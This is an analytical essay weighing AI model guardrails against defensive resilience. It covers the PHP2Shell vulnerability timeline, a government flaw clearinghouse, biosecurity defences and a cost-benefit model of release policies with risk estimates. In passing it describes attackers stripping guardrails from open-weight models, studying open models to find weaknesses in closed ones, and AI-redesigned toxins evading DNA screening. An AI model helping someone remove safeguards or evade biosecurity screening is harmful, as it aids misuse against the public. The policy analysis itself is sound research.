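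Not everyone who doubts the value of restricting models reaches this conclusion. Gomes, for instance, would counter large-scale misuse with limits on unapproved computing, filters, safety standards and legal liability. These measures all act on models, chips or their users, and none makes a target harder to hurt.

### From a flaw to an installed fix

About 70% of websites use PHP, a programming language whose security depends on a small group of volunteers and contractors. On October 21, 2026, the PHP project released fixes for two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a website's server without a password. In one flaw, a request that used up PHP's memory allowance at the wrong moment could make PHP leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid.

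Such a flaw stays dangerous until someone finds it, proves it matters, writes a fix, packages the fix for different systems and installs it on each server. For the more serious of the two PHP flaws, these stages took very different lengths of time.

| Stage | What happened | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a problem | A developer saw the first signs in 2024, but work on a fix stalled | About two years until anyone proved the danger |
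| Proving the danger | The security company Calif began an audit on July 30, 2026, and reported a working attack on August 11 | 12 days |
| Writing and packaging the fix | The PHP project released it on October 21 | 71 days |
| Installing it | Each server's operator has to act | Unfinished, and many may never do it |

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay that began in 2024 "a structural failure". At the time, nobody knew how to exploit the problem, and each proposed fix risked breaking other software or creating a new weakness. The security team decided by consensus and could not agree on a fix.

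Closed AI models sped up the next stage. Calif did its audit under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI program, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem on the same day as Calif. The Foundation had PHP scanned with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but it credits the reports from Calif, OpenAI and the security company Wiz with making the full danger clear. A powerful model evidently doesn't guarantee that defenders will recognize a particular flaw.

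The fix then took ten weeks, with several people working on it full time, according to an interview with one of the people who handled it in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026). The faulty pattern could appear in many places in the code, and missing one would have meant another release. PHP also publishes only source code, so the makers of Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and other systems had to package the fix before most operators could install it. Meanwhile, the team gave details to companies such as Cloudflare, which filter traffic on its way to websites, so that they could block attacks on sites that hadn't updated.

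### The leak, and why the attacks fizzled

The flaws stayed secret until October 20, two days before the planned release, when their official reference numbers began to circulate online. According to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, Calif also published a video of its attack by mistake. Then Chainguard, which had received the fix early, released it to its customers more than six hours before it was available to everyone else. Attackers could study the repaired software to work out the flaws. The PHP project brought its release forward by a day, and companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline.

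Some attackers had started before the leak. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to October 17. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, points out that these attackers may have stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes the traffic that reached a set of decoy servers over the first 48 hours. The earliest suspicious request came seven hours after the reference numbers began to circulate and about 16 hours before the fix. Only nine internet addresses sent attack traffic in that time.

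Kovacs (2026) reported on October 23, in *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge*, that criminals who control networks of hijacked devices were trying the flaws too, with no confirmed success. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* and the security analyst Adrian Sanabria reported much the same the following week. Attacks had worked against decoys, but Sanabria had seen no evidence of a real break-in, and every public attack program he knew of failed. He added that public programs are a poor guide to what criminals have in private.

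Whittaker credits the weeks of secret preparation with preventing many break-ins, but he also thinks everyone got lucky because the flaws were hard to exploit. A flaw in WordPress, which runs hundreds of millions of websites, suggests that luck mattered a great deal. It let anyone take over a standard installation with a single request. Searchlight Cyber, a security company, found the flaw in July 2026 with a closed OpenAI model, in about ten hours and for about $25 of computing. Attackers were trying it roughly 90 minutes after the fix came out, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). Jong (2026), in *Ninety minutes*, says his company, Patchstack, blocked more than 65,000 attempts over the following days.

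In both cases, researchers using AI found the flaw first. The WordPress flaw attracted far more attacks, even though nobody leaked it early. Two cases aren't enough to separate the effect of preparation from the effect of how hard each flaw was to exploit, but they give little reason to expect that the next easily exploited PHP flaw would attract as few attacks as the other flaw did.

On November 19, Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that another round of fixes included one for an incomplete PHP2Shell repair. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. We can't tell from the lack of mass attacks, because the alarm itself persuaded people to update or take their sites offline.

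### Where more money would help

Finding flaws now takes little effort compared with the work that follows. A $25 scan can create weeks of work for the software's maintainers, and most reports they receive are not useful. From July 1 to October 21, the PHP team published 15 confirmed flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were wrong, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) explains that a person reads each report and tries to reproduce the problem before the team gives a verdict. Project Glasswing also ran short of people for this kind of work.

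Funding maintainers would shorten this stage. As Commey argues, it also helps to spread the money among many maintainers, because they know different code, languages and places, and running more copies of one defensive system would not provide the same range of knowledge.

The last stage, getting the fix installed, is much harder to achieve with money. Greig cites a survey of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, which found that at least 758,000 (about 15%) used versions the project no longer updates. Cisco Talos estimated that roughly half of vulnerable PHP systems might never get the fix. The PHP team helped others adapt it for some older versions, but someone still has to know that a forgotten server exists and take responsibility for it. After a critical flaw emerged in 2021 in Log4j, a small logging tool used in many commercial products, finding and fixing the affected software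 took months of coordinated work, according to CyberScoop. Few of the companies selling those products had kept a record of the open-source code inside them.

Quick repairs also don't protect against flaws that only attackers know about. *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (webhosting.today, 2026) reports that one hosting company saw attempts to exploit cPanel, a program for managing web servers, on February 23. cPanel's maker issued its warning on April 28. Monitoring that detects a break-in and backups for recovering from one would have helped during those 64 days, since neither depends on knowing which flaw the attacker used.

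### Gold Eagle

The US government's main attempt to speed up this chain is Gold Eagle, a software-flaw clearinghouse launched in July 2026. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) says the Treasury, the Department of War and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, run it together. They aim to collect reports from AI developers, software maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure in one place, so that people don't scan the same code twice and the worst flaws get attention first. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) says that in August CISA and the Treasury launched a tool to screen and organize the reports.

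Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* reports the White House's statement that Gold Eagle had begun to take in and rank flaws. This does not show that Gold Eagle protects anyone. To show that, the government would have to publish how many flaws people fixed because of it, and how much sooner they fixed them.

Gold Eagle may also struggle to get the reports it needs. Companies take part voluntarily, and Paul Hastings' *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse* noted that nobody outside the program knew which ones had joined. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* says success depends on whether companies trust the system enough to share what they find. In July, K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) warned that the main legal protections for companies that share such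 information were due to expire on September 30.

A good clearinghouse could have helped with part of the PHP emergency. OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud companies that the PHP team didn't know how to reach, and a government body with a list of the right contacts would be well suited to that job. But Gold Eagle could not have settled the 2024 argument over how to repair the flaw, and it can't make anyone install an update.

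### Defences against biological weapons

Someone with a model's advice on making a biological weapon still needs materials, probably including custom-made DNA, and the disease still has to spread before it can kill many people. Defenders have a chance to intervene at each of these steps, whichever model the attacker used.

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, do both. SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation, offers free screening software, but the coverage and quality of screening are still the main obstacles. Kevin Esvelt's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested 38 suppliers with disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 shipped the fragments.

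Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, found that AI could redesign known toxins so that the software used to screen DNA orders often missed them. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the redesigned versions that were most likely to work. Screening can therefore improve, and it works whichever model the attacker uses. But as with guardrails, a customer refused by one supplier can go to another that doesn't screen, unless the law requires every supplier to do so.

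Early detection gives people more time to respond. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage before anyone there had developed paralysis, and health officials offered extra vaccine doses to the city's children aged one to nine. That system tested for a known virus. To catch a new one, laboratories have to read all the genetic material in a sample and recognize anything unfamiliar, which costs more. The US national sewage monitoring program cost about $125 million a year in 2025, when the White House proposed cutting that to $25 million.

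Of these defences, vaccines have the best evidence that they work. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) estimated that the vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths from the disease in a year. The US government's program to develop and buy them cost around $18 billion. The vaccines also came late. Britain approved the first fully tested one almost eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, when about 1.5 million people had died. A country can stockpile vaccines only against diseases it expects, as the United States does for smallpox.

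Masks and other protective equipment work against any disease that spreads through the air, including one nobody has identified. In a trial across 600 villages in Bangladesh, Abaluck and colleagues (2022) found that giving out masks and encouraging people to wear them reduced confirmed symptomatic COVID-19 by about 9%. Fewer than half of the villagers wore a mask properly, so the figure is a poor guide to how well good masks would protect essential workers who wore them all day. Supplies were the bigger problem in 2020, when American officials said the national stockpile held about 1% of the masks a severe pandemic would require. The whole stockpile, which includes medicines and vaccines, has since cost just under $1 billion a year. Disposable masks also expire, so a government has to keep buying them even in years without a pandemic.

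### What resilience can't do in time, or at all

Software updates can't protect a woman from fake sexual images of herself. She could remove every photo of herself from the internet, but few people can or should have to. Most existing defences begin after the harm. Under the Take It Down Act, American platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request, but everyone she knows may have seen it by then. Making AI tools refuse to create these images, and removing the tools that don't refuse, prevents harm that protecting the target can't.

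Defence is also slow compared with the lag of four to seven months in hacking. The PHP fix took less time than that once work began in earnest, but only after two years of indecision. Replacing hundreds of thousands of obsolete servers will take longer than the lag, as a new vaccine would have. Toner's plan depends on a buffer long enough to put the necessary defence in place, and the buffer for cheaply made abuse images had run out before most people knew they needed one. Some preparation can start before a dangerous model exists, because we already know that PHP's maintainers are overworked and that masks run out.

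Attackers can learn from published fixes, as the Firefox experiment showed. Spending more on finding and fixing flaws could therefore put organizations that are slow to install the fixes in more danger than before, unless they also get help installing them.

### Whether the two budgets compete

Most of the money for guardrails comes from different sources than the money for defences such as software updates. AI developers pay for guardrails and in return get fewer scandals, fewer lawsuits and better relations with governments. They would gain much less by paying to update a hospital's servers. If Anthropic switched off its filters tomorrow, the savings would probably go into research or lower prices rather than into making software such as PHP safer.

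Those who benefit from resilience often don't pay for it either. A German government agency funded the 2024 audit that led to the first signs of the PHP flaw. The PHP Foundation (2026) announced in May that a grant from Alpha-Omega, a project that supports open-source security, would help pay for its new security team. Constantin (2026) reported in *A structural failure* that after the October emergency, the foundation wanted the companies that run on PHP to contribute. Any one of those companies can let the others pay and still receive the fix, and cutting guardrails would not change that.

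Guardrails and these defences do compete for money and skilled people. Charities and governments that fund work on AI risk have fixed budgets, so a grant for better refusals can't go to sewage monitoring. Skilled people are even scarcer than money. An engineer who can design a good filter against hacking could probably also audit PHP, and a biologist who writes test questions for a model could help a DNA company improve its screening. AI developers pay for both kinds of work (Anthropic ran Glasswing and OpenAI runs Patch the Planet), so their managers face the choice directly.

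Guardrails and defences of this kind each reduce the amount of harm the other averts. In the invented example, a thousand people would do 1,000 units of harm, and guardrails avert 632 of them. If another thousand people go straight to unguarded models and do 1,000 units more, a defence that halves the damage of every attack would avert 1,000 of the 2,000 units on its own. With guardrails already in place, 1,368 units remain and the defence averts 684. The guardrails' contribution also falls, from 632 units to 316, because the defence would have prevented half of that harm anyway.

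That example treats guardrails and other defences as separate, but against software flaws they can depend on each other. A guardrail may give maintainers a head start on fixing flaws, but most of it is wasted if nobody pays them to do the work.

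## Adding up costs and benefits

Guardrails prevent some misuse but also hinder some defenders, so their value depends on how the two effects compare. The method for assessing marginal risk can't make this comparison because, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, it has no way to weigh the benefits of an open release against the risks. Commey weighs them in the larger calculation from which the head-start formula comes.

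### Three groups and four release policies

Commey imagines a developer with a new model that is useful for both attack and defence. Determined attackers will look for a substitute if they can't have it. Casual misusers will misuse it only if it is easy to get. The defenders are many separate maintainers and organizations, each looking after different software. The developer has four options:

- Keep the model closed.
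- Give it to selected defenders first and publish the weights later.
- Publish the weights at once, with guardrails that users can remove.
- Publish the weights at once, with few restrictions.

Each policy's welfare score is the benefit to ordinary users, such as privacy and a choice of suppliers, minus the harm from attacks. Part of that harm comes from casual misuse. The rest depends on how far attackers' abilities exceed defenders', and it grows faster as the gap widens. Publishing the weights also brings a one-time deduction, because the developer can never take them back. Benefits and harms a year from now count about 70% as much as the same ones today.

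The central result is that keeping the model closed gives attackers an advantage in access if and only if they find substitutes faster than defenders. In Commey's baseline, determined attackers take an average of 1.05 years to find a substitute and defenders take 1.43, so 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have one after a year. Publishing the weights would have given the model to the other 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders, so keeping it closed holds back a larger share of defenders. If attackers instead took five years on average and defenders eight months, publishing the weights would add almost four times as much to attackers' abilities after a year as to defenders'.

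Publication can give defenders the larger gain in access and still be the worse policy. This calculation assumes that casual misusers rarely find a substitute, so publication gives them nearly everything the model can do. The same ability may also help attackers do more damage than it helps defenders prevent.

Commey also considers a hostile government that already has an equivalent model. Keeping the new model closed doesn't weaken that government, and it deprives defenders of help. Closure can be worthwhile only if it prevents enough casual misuse or irreversible loss. The waste argument in effect depends on every attacker already having an equivalent model, as the government does.

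### What removable guardrails are worth

The two policies of immediate publication differ only in whether the model comes with guardrails. Commey assumes that determined attackers remove them and lose nothing by it, which concedes the waste argument's main point. Any gain from guardrails therefore has to come from casual misusers, and it has to outweigh the inconvenience to defenders. With a few terms combined, the equation for the simpler version of the calculation is:

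**gain from guardrails = (δm − βfd − a)/ρ + i**

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| δ (delta) | Share of casual misuse that guardrails deter | 0.62 |
| *m* | Yearly harm from casual misuse without guardrails | 0.62 |
| β (beta) | Harm prevented by each unit of defensive ability | 1 |
| *f* | Share of their ability that defenders lose to guardrails | 0.13 |
| *d* | Defenders' ability with the published model | 1.50 |
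| *a* | Other yearly benefits lost because of guardrails | 0.06 |
| ρ (rho) | Yearly discount rate | 0.35 |
| *i* | Extra one-time cost of publishing without guardrails | 0.14 |

Commey gives no baseline value for β, so setting it to 1 is a further assumption. Each year guardrails prevent 0.62 × 0.62 = 0.384 units of casual misuse. Defenders lose 0.13 × 1.50 = 0.195 units and other users lose 0.06, which leaves a yearly gain of 0.129. Dividing by the discount rate gives a total of 0.37 for all future years, and adding the 0.14 brings the gain to about 0.51.

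The units are arbitrary, so the break-even point is more informative than the size of the gain. With the other values unchanged, guardrails are worth having if they deter more than about 33% of casual misuse. If they deter the assumed 62%, they are worth having as long as they reduce defenders' ability by less than about 25%.

Guardrails do not deter people who switch to an unguarded model, so δ corresponds to *b* × (1 − *s* × *r*) in the formula for harm averted. In the first invented example for that formula, guardrails averted 63% of the harm, far above the break-even point. When 90% of those blocked switched to a tool 90% as useful, guardrails averted only 15%, well below it. If guardrails block 80% of casual misusers and the substitute is 90% as useful, they break even when about 65% of those blocked switch.

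Commey assumed all these values for illustration rather than measuring them. The 13% loss to defenders is a different quantity from the 12% refusal rate in the student competition, although the numbers are close. The break-even point also depends on the form of the calculation. In Commey's full version, guardrails produce a gain of 0.84 with the same baseline, and the break-even point is about 14%. Defenders with the published model are already ahead of attackers in that version, so losing some of their ability hurts them less.

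### Which policy comes out ahead

Commey compared all four policies at the baseline and then at 2,048 other settings, which varied thirteen of the assumptions at once. The table shows how often each policy had the highest score under his main ranges for those assumptions and under wider ones.

| Policy | Baseline score | Best policy, main ranges | Best policy, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first | −1.07 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
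| Open weights with guardrails | −1.11 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Closed | −1.46 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with few restrictions | −1.96 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The percentages depend on which settings Commey chose to try, so they are not probabilities. When he narrowed the ranges, keeping the model closed was best in only 7.7% of settings, compared with 32.3% in the wide ranges. Someone who wanted to support or oppose closed models could change the result considerably just by choosing the ranges. The most robust finding is that publishing with few restrictions is seldom the best option, and even that assumes guardrails deter a fair amount of casual misuse.

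In the game designed by Landolt and colleagues, the strategy of giving defenders the model first won far more often, probably in part because attackers in the game can't get a comparable model elsewhere.

In this calculation, the amount of casual misuse strongly affects whether a model should stay closed. In the main ranges, closed access was best in 2.5% of settings where casual misuse was lowest and 38.2% where it was highest. The debate over guardrails tends to focus on determined attackers, but how quickly they found substitutes had a smaller effect. Closed access was best in 25.3% of settings where they were slowest and 12.9% where they were fastest.

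That result follows partly from Commey's assumption that a closed model prevents 96% of the casual misuse that an open one without guardrails would cause. The figure is plausible for a tool that has no easy substitute, but it is far too high for fake sexual images, because someone who is refused can find a website that makes them.

### Many small harms or one catastrophe

The calculation treats casual misuse as a steady flow of harm, which suits fraud much better than a biological attack. This would matter if a guardrail stopped, say, a thousand casual misusers but none of ten determined attackers, who all switched to an equally good model.

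If the harm is fraud, each casual misuser might steal $1,000 and each determined attacker $10,000. The two groups together would steal $1.1 million. The guardrail would prevent $1 million of this, or 91%.

Now suppose the harm is a catastrophe that needs only one success. Each determined attacker has a 5% chance of causing it and each casual misuser a 0.01% chance. To find the chance that at least one of them succeeds, we multiply together everyone's chances of failing and subtract the result from 1:

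**1 − (0.95¹⁰ × 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) = 46%**

Without the casual misusers, the chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The guardrail has stopped 99% of the people but removed only about an eighth of the risk. Stopping two of the ten determined attackers instead would have reduced the risk as much.

The main reason is that a difficult task concentrates the chance of success in a few skilled people. Overlap has a smaller effect. In some cases where a casual misuser would have succeeded, a determined attacker would have succeeded anyway. Overlap hardly matters when the total chance is around 1%, because two successes are very unlikely.

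A guardrail can still reduce the risk from the ten if the unguarded model they use instead is worse. If using that model halves each attacker's chance of success, the chance of catastrophe falls from 40% to 22%. If the model is 90% as good and their chances fall in proportion, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 37%. The quality of the best unguarded model therefore matters more for preventing a catastrophe than the number of people a guardrail turns away.

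### Fraud and abuse images

Both of these harms add up case by case, and guardrails prevent them mainly when the person refused gives up.

The total losses from fraud are better known than AI's part in them. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with losses of $16.6 billion, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). The complaints include crimes other than fraud, many victims never report, and the total doesn't show how much of the loss involved AI. We can only guess what share of fraud is committed by people who would give up if an AI model refused to help. It is probably small, because many people who commit fraud do it for a living and have good reason to find another tool.

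The case for guardrails is stronger for abuse images, because casual users seem to cause much of the harm, as in the Grok episode, though the share who would switch to unguarded models is still a guess. Guardrails also hinder legitimate users little here, since hardly any defensive work requires making nude images from strangers' photos. If the loss to defenders is zero in Commey's simpler equation, guardrails break even by deterring less than 2% of casual misuse. The exact figure means little, but a guardrail that barely hinders legitimate users needs to stop very few people to be worth having.

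### Cyberattacks

Most harm from hacking also builds up from many separate thefts and ransoms, but a single attack through widely used software can do far more damage than the rest.

Anterola and colleagues estimate harm by multiplying the number of attacks by their chance of success and the damage each does, then adding up the totals for different kinds of attacker. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and assume how much a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, access controls would have to cut attackers' exposure to the model to about 1.5% of what it would be with public access. That implies about $67 billion a year of added harm if the model were public.

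The $67 billion estimate depends on assumptions about how much AI helps each kind of attacker. Anterola and colleagues say their evidence is strongest for the total cost of cybercrime and weakest for how well access controls work, which matters most for a decision about guardrails. The estimate is also hard to check against events. An extra $67 billion would raise the world total by about 13%, but that rise could easily go unnoticed because the total might be half or twice the central figure. Harm could therefore have increased a lot in the month after GLM-5.3's release, even though there was no visible disaster.

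It isn't clear whether AI helps skilled or unskilled attackers more. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates that AI raises the risk in seven of nine attack scenarios, but neither group consistently benefits more. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Without knowing how the added harm divides between the two groups, we can't tell whether hacking is closer to the fraud example or the catastrophe example.

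### Biological attacks

A deliberate epidemic is the clearest case in which one success is a catastrophe. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the yearly chance that an individual or a very small group causes one. He divided the people who might try into three groups and compared the present with a future in which AI teaches laboratory skills well. In that future, AI adds ten percentage points to the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza, and it also helps them plan an attack. The last row of the table comes from multiplying his figures for each group.

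| | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus, now | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could make it with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would succeed in the rest of the operation | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, now | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
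| Would try if AI helped | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |
| Share of the total risk, now and with AI | 74%, then 21% | 19%, then 60% | 6%, then 18% |

Righetti also assumes that one released virus in five would start an epidemic. On that assumption, a good AI teacher would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%. At present, most of the risk comes from a small number of experts, as in the invented catastrophe. With a good AI teacher, nearly four fifths of the risk would come from people without a PhD in laboratory biology, so turning away novices would matter a great deal.

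But a novice who wants to start an epidemic has a stronger motive than a casual misuser. Even if he has little skill, he can try a second model without knowing any biology. Guardrails protect people from him only as long as the unguarded models he can find are less useful for learning than the guarded ones, and hardly anyone has measured how much less useful they are.

Righetti considers the evidence strongest for the number of people in each group and the severity of epidemics, and weakest for how many people would try and whether a known virus would spread. His estimates of the yearly risk with AI range from 0.15% to about 13%. Six experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the estimates gave similar middle values, but they had seen his figures first. Anterola and colleagues considered the evidence on biological risk too limited to justify any numerical estimate.

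If Righetti is roughly right, cost is a weak objection to guardrails against this threat. He values the added deaths at about $100 billion a year, with a range from $10 billion to $1 trillion. Delaying them by six months would be worth about $50 billion, or $5 billion at the bottom of the range. If guardrails cost Anthropic $485 million a year (5% of its expected 2025 costs), they would pay for themselves by delivering 1% of the delay's value, or 10% at the bottom of the range. This comparison applies only once AI can teach that well, and only while no unguarded model offers the same help. It also leaves out the harm to legitimate scientists whose requests the guardrails block.

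A larger survey seems to give stronger support for guardrails. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports 46 experts' estimates of the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. It fell to 0.4% if the world also adopted safeguards against users tricking AI models and required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

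However, the experts were also told to assume that the leading models were closed. They were therefore estimating what guardrails and screening could do when no leading model can be downloaded, whereas the waste argument assumes that one can. The result also combines guardrails with DNA screening, so it doesn't show how much either would achieve alone.

### The missing numbers

Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured well enough to decide between release policies. The list below starts with his six and adds two that follow from the differences between kinds of harm.

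- How long determined attackers need to get an adequate substitute by any route, including theft. The lag between release dates doesn't show when an attacker has a working copy.
- How long defenders need to get a substitute they may legally use, and what it costs them.
- How long defenders take to turn access to a model into working protection.
- How many people would cause harm only because a model was easy to get, and how much harm they would do.
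- How much extra protection comes from giving more defenders access, and whether a given ability helps attack or defence more.
- How often guardrails block legitimate defensive work, how long it takes to get an exception, and whether defenders can keep sensitive data on their own systems.
- What share of the people whom a guardrail blocks switch to another tool, measured separately for casual misusers and determined attackers.
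- How each kind of harm divides between the many people who do a little and the few who could do a great deal.

These quantities also affect one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers may be able to study open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Better open-weight models could therefore reduce the share of people that guardrails on closed models block, and give those who are still blocked a better substitute. Commey recommends that developers review a release decision whenever a new foreign model appears, the cost of running models falls sharply, someone removes a model's guardrails, or defenders fail to deliver the repairs they promised.
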